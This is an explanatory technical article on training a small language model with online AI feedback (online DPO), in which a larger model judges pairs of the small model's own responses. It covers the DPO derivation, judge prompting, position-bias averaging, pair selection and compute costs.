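# Training a small language model on a larger model's preferences between its own current responses

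## Preference training and the terms it uses

Online AI feedback (OAIF) trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model in training, usually a small one, writes two responses to a prompt. A second language model, usually larger, picks the better response, and the training program immediately adjusts the first model to favour that response over the other. The adjusted model then answers the next prompt. Guo, Zhang and colleagues described the method in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (February 2024), in work done largely at Google DeepMind. It is also called online DPO, after direct preference optimisation, the loss function that most versions use.

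The policy is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is a whole response, and the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The judge is the language model that picks the better response. Papers also call it the annotator, the labeller or the teacher.

### From example answers to comparisons

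Pretraining trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text. Developers then train it to answer requests through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers to a set of prompts, token by token. The resulting model, before any preference training, is the SFT baseline, and most experiments on preference training measure their gains against it.

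Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the weaknesses of training a model only to imitate example answers. Good examples are expensive to write, and a fixed set of them does not follow changes in what users want. Qualities like tone or politeness often have no single right answer to imitate. People usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They also find comparing easier than grading. In early trials, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

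The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The user preferred the second response. The pair records only that preference, so a model can't learn from it whether the user preferred the correct name or the cautious advice.

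Such labels are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices of the best of four short texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. On summaries of forum posts, they agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time. This is partly because the options all come from one policy and often resemble each other. Any method that compares a model's responses with one another has the same problem, whether a person or a model does the labelling.

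### The reward model and the RLHF objective

A pair gives only a direction, and most optimisers need a quantity. The usual bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

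Here y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, so comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this invariance.

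A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to score well on the reward model, with a brake. Its objective is

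$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the initial policy, usually the SFT baseline. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

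Without the penalty, the policy can start producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues give this as one reason for including the penalty, and they also use it to keep text coherent when the labels concern only style. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

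Generating text involves a series of discrete choices, so developers cannot directly differentiate through the sampled responses. Instead, they use reinforcement learning: they sample responses, score them, and raise the probability of those that score better than expected. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

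### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective but removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines of algebra.

Because the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Maximising that is the same as minimising the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by reward:

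$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of π\*, the quantity to minimise for each prompt is KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions match, so π\* is the optimal policy. Under π\*, each extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to the other responses by e, about 2.7.

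This solution is useless as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging turns it into an expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, and it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models. Replacing the unknown π\* with the policy in training, and asking for the policy that makes the observed labels most likely, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

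$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket acts as a reward that the policy defines by its own probabilities. Write r̂(x, y) for β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

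Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight that sets the strength of this change. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. If β is 0.1, a common setting, and the chosen response has since gained 5 units of log-probability (making it about 150 times likelier) while the rejected one has lost 5, the implicit rewards differ by 1 and the weight falls to 0.27. If the policy had moved the opposite way, the weight would be 0.73. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore influence training more than pairs it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

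However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls more. The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, and its proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can take any form. A small network partway through training meets none of these conditions exactly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that DPO does not guarantee how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

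The loss accepts preference pairs from any source. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model and asking people to label them, but add that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets. When another model wrote the responses, they suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen ones so that the reference model more closely resembles that source. This procedure does not collect judgments of the responses the policy currently writes.

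### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

On-policy training is easy to confuse with online feedback, but the first term describes where the responses in a preference pair came from, and the second describes when they were labeled. Training is on-policy when the current policy generated the responses, and off-policy when anything else did, including an earlier version of the same policy. Online feedback consists of labels given to newly sampled responses during training, while offline feedback is a fixed set of labels collected before training.

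Offline DPO is both offline and off-policy. Guo and colleagues stress that it is off-policy even if the starting policy wrote the whole dataset, because the first update makes the policy a different model from the one that wrote the responses. Online feedback can also be combined with off-policy data, for example if a judge labels another model's new responses during training. Training cannot stay on-policy with offline labels, because nobody can label a response before it exists.

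Papers use "online" and "on-policy" inconsistently. Guo and colleagues' formal definition of online learning also requires freshly sampled responses, so in their paper the online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions nearly always coincide. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, treat on-policy and off-policy as subdivisions of online methods. Lanchantin and colleagues replace the online/offline dichotomy with a scale based on s, the number of updates between the times when the program that generates responses receives a new copy of the policy. Offline training has s = ∞, fully online training has s = 1, and they call the settings in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, semi-online.

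RLHF shows why the age of a response and the age of a label need separate treatment. Its reinforcement learning phase is on-policy, and the reward model scores each new response immediately. But the reward model learned from human judgements of responses from an earlier policy. As training proceeds, the policy's responses become less and less like the reward model's training data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a reward model stale.

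### Why a model does the labelling

The direct remedy is to have people label the policy's new responses during training. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, retraining their reward model 19 times on new human labels during a run. The program paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule, and it kept at least 1,000 comparisons in the queue so that the labellers would not run out. Even so, the summarisation runs used only 60,000 human labels for 2 million training episodes, and the reward model scored the rest.

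Online DPO has no reward model to generalise from a limited set of labels, so every pair in every batch needs its own label. Guo and colleagues report that a visible change in a model's behaviour took about 2,000 training steps, or roughly 256,000 samples. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries in 2023 cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4, which read each pair twice. At those rates, 256,000 comparisons would cost about $170,000 with people and $15,000 with a model, excluding the cost of training the annotators. A model is also available at any hour, without breaks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists cost and the need for labels on the trained model's own responses as the two main problems of preference data. Each makes the other worse, because labelling fresh responses is most worthwhile when labels are cheap enough to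 discard.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began replacing the human labeller in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm, partly so that they could change the objective without a new round of labelling. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a model two responses to a harmful prompt, and asked it in a multiple-choice question which response better fitted a principle. They mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it. They named the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

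DPO followed in May 2023, still intended for human labels. That September, Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF directly with RLHF. In their main set-up, as in the later method, a large model labelled pairs for a smaller one. The labeller was an off-the-shelf PaLM 2 Large, and the policy was built on PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the experiment. The version of their paper published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning includes a variant called direct-RLAIF, in which the judge grades each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. This keeps the reward signal from going stale as the policy changes, but it still requires reinforcement learning.

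Meanwhile, other researchers were adapting DPO to use new preference pairs generated during training. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained a model in rounds. After training on the existing pairs, the method generated four new responses per prompt, used a fixed reward model to pick the best and worst as a new pair, and trained again. With the DPO loss, this is called iterative DPO. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) dropped the separate reward model and had the policy, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, grade its own responses out of 5 between rounds. A month later, Guo and colleagues introduced OAIF, which shortened each round to a single update and allowed any language model to be the judge, including one stronger than the policy.

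| Method | Reward model needed? | Responses fresh? | Labels fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No, from a fixed dataset | No |
| RLHF | Yes, trained on human labels | Yes | Scores are; the human labels behind them are not |
| RLAIF | Yes, trained on AI labels (direct-RLAIF: no) | Yes | Scores are; the AI labels behind them are not |
| Iterative DPO | Yes for Xu and colleagues; no for Yuan and colleagues | At the start of each round | At the start of each round |
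| Online DPO with a language model as judge (OAIF) | No | Yes, at every update | Yes, at every update |

The classification of iterative DPO is disputed. Guo and colleagues list it as on-policy with online feedback, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also concludes that it is best understood as on-policy. Under the strict definition, which Guo and colleagues themselves give in an appendix, only the first update of each round is on-policy. The difference matters in practice. Yuan and colleagues built 3,964 pairs for their first round of DPO and trained in batches of 16, so after one pass the policy was about 250 updates away from the model that wrote the responses.

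The term online DPO can also refer to training with a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues use it for experiments in which an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranks the responses. The responses and scores are fresh, but the reward model was trained beforehand on preferences, so it has the same exposure to unfamiliar text as in RLHF. OAIF is narrower and refers to training in which a prompted language model chooses between the responses.

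## The training loop, step by step

An OAIF run starts with a set of prompts, an SFT baseline, a judge and a loss function for preference pairs. Guo and colleagues took their prompts from three public preference datasets and ignored the responses and labels that came with them. One dataset consists of Reddit posts to summarise, a task called TL;DR. The other two come from Anthropic and contain conversations that test whether an assistant is helpful or harmless. Training then repeats five steps:

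1. Draw a prompt x from the set.
2. Sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the policy with its current parameters θ.
3. Show the judge the prompt and both responses, and mark the one it prefers as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Compute the loss on this pair from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each response.
5. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, discard the pair, and return to step 1.

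The reference model remains the SFT baseline throughout. In practice, each pass through the loop processes a batch of 128 prompts and averages their gradients.

In most of the original experiments, the policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small and the judge was PaLM 2 Large. Guo and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, using a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 150 warm-up steps. They set β to 0.1 for DPO. They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. The responses therefore come from a slightly sharper distribution than the one in the loss, though this is still usually called on-policy sampling.

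Guo and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 256,000 samples to visibly change the policy's behaviour. That is 2,000 batches of 128 pairs, for which the policy generates 512,000 responses. The estimate comes from a passage concluding that a single user could not supply enough labels to personalise a model. Their longest TL;DR curves run to 12,000 steps, or about 1.5 million pairs.

### What the gradient leaves out

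The parameters θ affect an online loss in two ways. They set the probabilities inside the loss, and they also determine which responses the policy writes, and so which pairs the judge sees. For one prompt, the expected loss is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(y_w,y_l;\theta)\big]$$

and its full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big)\big]$$

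The first term changes the probabilities of the responses already in the batch, and the second accounts for how a change in θ would alter the pairs that the policy generates. OAIF keeps only the first term by placing a "stop-gradient" on sampling and labelling, which makes the training program treat the two responses and the label as constants.

The second term is left out partly for convenience, since estimating it would require the noisy sampling-based methods of reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to avoid. Including it could also let the policy lower its expected loss without writing better responses. The loss is high when the policy and the judge rank two responses differently, so the policy could reduce it by no longer writing such pairs.

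The omission doesn't change the average update at the first step, because every pair then has the same loss, log 2, and the second term averages to zero. The first term also has a simple meaning at that point. Averaged over pairs and labels, the DPO update is 2β times the gradient of the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response to one from a frozen copy of the policy.

After that, the training no longer descends a single fixed objective, because each update changes the distribution that the next batch comes from. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyzes where such a process can settle. Its clearest result is for IPO, an alternative to the DPO loss: with the stop-gradient in place, the expected IPO gradient is identical to the update from self-play in a game between two copies of the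 policy. Each copy is rewarded for writing the preferred response and receives a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The fixed point is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can do better by changing alone.

The result for online DPO is weaker. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, where the expected update is zero. But Calandriello and colleagues show that in a problem with two possible responses, the equilibrium of the game is not a stationary point of online DPO unless the judge is indifferent between them.

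### One update in numbers

At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the DPO loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 = 0.693 for every pair. The gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, multiplied by βσ(0) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Now take a pair from later in the run. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +1.0, which makes it 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −0.5, which makes it 0.61 times as likely. Then

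- the margin is 0.1 × (1.0 − (−0.5)) = 0.15;
- the loss is −log σ(0.15) = 0.621;
- the gradient weight is 0.1 × σ(−0.15) = 0.1 × 0.463 = 0.046.

The policy has just generated both responses and has not been trained on either. Their log-ratios differ from zero because earlier updates on other pairs have changed how the policy generates text in general. In offline DPO, by contrast, a margin can grow because the policy was trained on the same pair in a previous pass over the dataset.

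If the judge had preferred the other response, the margin would be −0.15, the loss 0.771 and the weight 0.054. A label that contradicts the policy therefore gets only 16% more weight than one that agrees with it. At β = 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by about 11 before the weight falls to half its initial value, so DPO gives nearly all pairs similar weight for a good part of training.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The update pushes these up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. If the two responses open with the same words, the contributions from those words cancel exactly, so the update acts only from the first token where the responses differ, and a pair of identical responses produces no update.

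### Large margins under DPO, IPO and SLiC

Any differentiable loss on preference pairs fits into step 4. Guo and colleagues also tried identity policy optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), both from 2023. All three losses depend on the same quantity, the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

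$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1-\beta h)$$

The DPO, SLiC and IPO losses differ in how they treat a large gap h. DPO keeps widening the gap, with a gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero. SLiC widens it with a constant gradient until h reaches 1/β, then stops. IPO moves h toward a target of 1/(2β) and reduces it if it overshoots.

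The table gives the negative derivative of each loss with respect to h, using the original settings of β = 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC. A negative value means that the loss narrows the gap. Because Adafactor rescales gradients, only comparisons within a column are very informative.

| Gap h | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 (the worked example) | 0.046 | −2 | 0.002 |
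| 10 | 0.027 | −19 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −99 | 0.002 |

IPO's target at this setting is a gap of only 0.5, so in the worked example it would already be shrinking the gap. SLiC's cut-off is a gap of 500. On a 50-token summary, reaching that would take an average shift of 10 units of log-probability per token, so the gap almost certainly never reached the cut-off and SLiC kept pushing it wider with constant strength.

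IPO's pull-back addresses a weakness of DPO. If a judge always prefers one response to another, DPO keeps widening the gap between their log-ratios without limit, and the policy can drift towards always giving a single answer. Calandriello and colleagues note that IPO's squared term prevents this by keeping the log-ratios close to those of the reference model. In the online setting, old pairs are not reused, so the correction has to come through new ones.

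### Choosing the two responses

The simplest pair is two independent samples, but they are often so alike that the label is close to random. A common alternative is to sample several responses, score them, and pair the best with the worst, as Xu and colleagues did in iterative DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes online DPO itself as using these best-and-worst pairs.

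*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that taking the best and worst of K samples roughly amounts to drawing the chosen response from a version of the policy tilted towards high reward, and the rejected one from a version tilted away from it. This sharpens the contrast between the two responses, but the rejected one is no longer typical of what the policy writes. A milder variant pairs an ordinary sample with a best-of-N sample, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reports that this variant improves online DPO.

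The extra responses are cheap to score with a reward model, which reads each one once. They are expensive with a judge that only compares. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and a judge that reads each pair in both orders, as in OAIF, needs 56 readings to compare them all, against two for a plain pair. (A knockout tournament would need fewer, but it finds the best response more reliably than the worst.)

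Sampling more candidates per prompt may not improve results much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studied Direct Nash Optimization, a method related to online DPO. It samples several responses per prompt, adds one from a stronger model, has a judge score them all, and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by a minimum margin. It also works in large batches and resets the reference model to the current policy at each round. Varying the number of policy samples from 1 to 7 changed the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o by at most 2.1 percentage points, and varying the minimum margin from 1 to 5 changed it by at most 2.4 points.

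These were single runs, so differences of that size could be noise. The stronger model's response was always among the candidates, so even one policy sample was enough to make a pair. The sweep therefore doesn't show how much best-of-N helps when the policy writes every response. Removing either the stronger model's responses or the pairs carried over from earlier rounds lowered the score by 6 to 10 points.

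### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the most informative pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO against picking pairs at random.

Their active method first kept the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its sampled responses, then kept the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in implicit reward. Both methods had the same labelling budget. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and each run lasted 625 steps with a batch size of 64. Oh and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds. They used several judges, from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and measured win rates against the SFT baseline and average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

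The runs with a GPT-5 model as judge are the closest to OAIF:

| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
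| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random choice won all six comparisons, and it had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. Active selection was also about 20 times slower. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on an H200 GPU, against 9 seconds for random choice. Most of the difference comes from generating a pool of candidates and computing the selection scores.

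Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might still make training more stable. With Gemma-2B and a safety reward model, random selection lost 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across seeds, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. Active selection lost nothing in that setting. But in their experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and the weak reward model on general instructions, active selection lost 9.4 points and random selection gained 1.1. With three seeds per setting, a single collapsed run determines the average, so the evidence for a stabilising effect looks weak.

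The negative result covers only one rule for selecting pairs, and that rule may be a poor one. It favors pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, which means that reward already ranks one response well above the other. If the judge's label matches that ranking, DPO gives the pair a smaller weight than average, so the label is partly wasted.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, got a positive result with a different rule: they look for pairs in which the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Identifying these pairs requires labels, so their method, DOTA, sorts the prompts into clusters, labels a few pairs from each, and then draws more prompts from the clusters where the policy disagrees most with the labels. A bonus for rarely visited clusters keeps the data varied. DOTA selects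 prompts before the policy generates responses, so the policy generates none for the prompts left out.

For Llama-3-8B, training on every prompt took 19.8 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each) and reached an average of 42.4% on objective benchmarks. Training on a random 30% of the prompts took 5.8 exaFLOPs and reached 39.3%. Training on the 30% that DOTA selected took 6.0 exaFLOPs and reached 42.8%. Two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern.

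Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the labels and trained in three large rounds, so their set-up is quite different from OAIF's. Still, the two studies are compatible. Choosing *prompts* before generation saves generating and labelling responses, whereas Oh and colleagues' method had to generate and score a pool of candidates before choosing any.

### What a step costs

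In each OAIF step at the original batch size, the policy generates 256 responses and the judge evaluates each of the 128 pairs twice, once in each order. The reference model then scores all 256 responses, and the policy does a forward and a backward pass over them.

The judge can easily account for most of the computation. In one example, the policy has 2 billion parameters and the judge has 70 billion, the prompt is 300 tokens long, the two responses are 100 tokens each, and the judge's instructions are 400 tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, reading or writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Writing the two responses then takes about 3 trillion operations, scoring them with the reference model takes another 3 trillion, and the training pass takes 10 trillion. The judge's two readings take 250 trillion, or 94% of the total.

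With a small scorer, the split of compute is quite different. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that generation and labelling together took about a third of the compute in their full run, and training took the rest.

How long a step takes depends on more than the amount of arithmetic. A judge that only has to name the better response can process the whole text in parallel and produce a single token, while the policy has to write its responses one token at a time. Software built for training is also slow at generation. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a specialised generation library was 12 times as fast as a standard training library at generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model. In a strictly sequential loop, the hardware that trains the policy is idle until the responses and labels arrive.

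Noukhovitch and colleagues reduce the waiting by overlapping the steps. Some GPUs generate the next batch of responses while the others train on the previous one, so the policy always learns from responses that are one update old. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on four GPUs, this reached the same quality as the sequential loop in about 25% less time. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster with no loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4. Online DPO was more robust to old responses than the other algorithms they tried, including PPO. They used a reward model to label the responses, though. A large prompted judge takes longer, especially if it writes out its reasoning first, so overlapping the steps could save more waiting time.

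Others sample less often. *Humanline* (2025) generates new responses once per round instead of at every step, having found that sampling at every step was slower and more expensive and gave worse results. To avoid the cost of frequent judge calls, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) generates a whole batch of pairs before DPO training starts or resumes.

If the judge is still the bottleneck, the trainer can reuse each batch for several updates. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried up to three updates per batch. Policies with 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses, but they drifted further from the SFT baseline for a given win rate.

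## How the judge turns two responses into a label

The judge in OAIF is an off-the-shelf language model with no special training in judging, so its prompt has to state the whole goal of the smaller model's training. For summaries, Guo and colleagues used a prompt from Lee and colleagues. It opens with roughly 300 words of instructions, much like those given to human raters, that define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The Reddit post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, come next. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2".

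The training program doesn't ask the judge to write an answer. It reads the log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that the judge gives to those two tokens and applies a softmax, which rescales them so that they sum to one:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.56, "2" a probability of 0.14, and other tokens the remaining 0.30, then p₁ is 0.56/0.70 = 0.80. This calculation always produces a number, even when the judge was more likely to start with "Both" or a refusal.

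The wording of the prompt has a modest effect. In Lee and colleagues' tests with PaLM 2 Large, the judge's labels on summaries matched human labels 76.1% of the time when the prompt just asked which summary was better, and 77.4% of the time with the detailed instructions. The instructions made less difference for dialogue. Adding worked examples to the summary prompt lowered agreement, to 69.8% with eight examples.

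### Averaging over both orders

The order of the responses affects the judge's label. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 label each pair of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. The large model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 18% of pairs, the small model on 21%, and the extra-small model on 56%. In those cases, the large model nearly always favoured the summary shown first, whereas the two smaller models nearly always favoured the one shown second, so a fixed correction wouldn't suit every judge.

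OAIF instead has the judge read each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when A comes second. The average is 0.70, so A becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one. If the judge had given A only 0.35 in the second reading, it would have preferred a different response in each order, but A would still have been chosen because the average would have been 0.575.

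A simple model shows why averaging over the two orders works. Let d be the judge's real preference for A over B, measured in log-odds, and let b be a bonus for whichever response comes first. The judge gives A a probability of σ(d + b) when A comes first and σ(d − b) when A comes second. The average of the two is above one half exactly when d is positive, however large b is. In the worked example, d is 0.90 and b is 0.49. Without position bias, the judge would have given A a probability of 0.71, which is very close to the average.

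With a strong position bias, averaging still gives the right winner, but the result barely reflects how clear the preference is. If d is 0.5 and b is 3, the readings are 0.97 and 0.08 and their average is 0.52, although the unbiased probability would be 0.62. The bias also cancels only if the bonus is the same whichever response is in the favoured position. Averaging does not remove a bias towards features of the response itself, such as its length.

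### Scoring each response alone

Alternatively, the judge can read one response at a time and grade it, as in direct-RLAIF. There the program reads the probabilities of the score tokens from 1 to 10 and computes the expected score:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the judge assigns response A a 60% probability of scoring 7 and 40% of scoring 8, for a weighted average of 7.4. It assigns response B 30% for a 6, 55% for a 7 and 15% for an 8, for an average of 6.85. The most likely score is 7 for both, so keeping only that score would produce a tie and no label to train on.

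When a judge's most likely scores for two responses tie, its expected scores can still show which response is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using the expected score beat using the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and tests. When they used the most likely score on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. The expected score picked the correct response in about 70% of those ties.

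Researchers disagree about whether single scores or pairwise choices give better labels. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared single scores, which they called AI reward, with pairwise choices, which they called AI preference. They used the same three tasks as Guo and colleagues, with 1,000 pairs per task and ten judges, and counted the response with the higher score as the preferred one. Scores agreed with human labels more often than choices did in all 28 combinations of judge and task for which they had results. The table shows agreement with human labels for five of the judges, with single scores before the slash and pairwise choices after it.

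| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 75.0% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 71.2% | 73.9% / 67.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 75.9% / 67.8% | 72.4% / 68.6% | 72.1% / 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% / 68.5% | 72.4% / 67.4% | 74.4% / 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |

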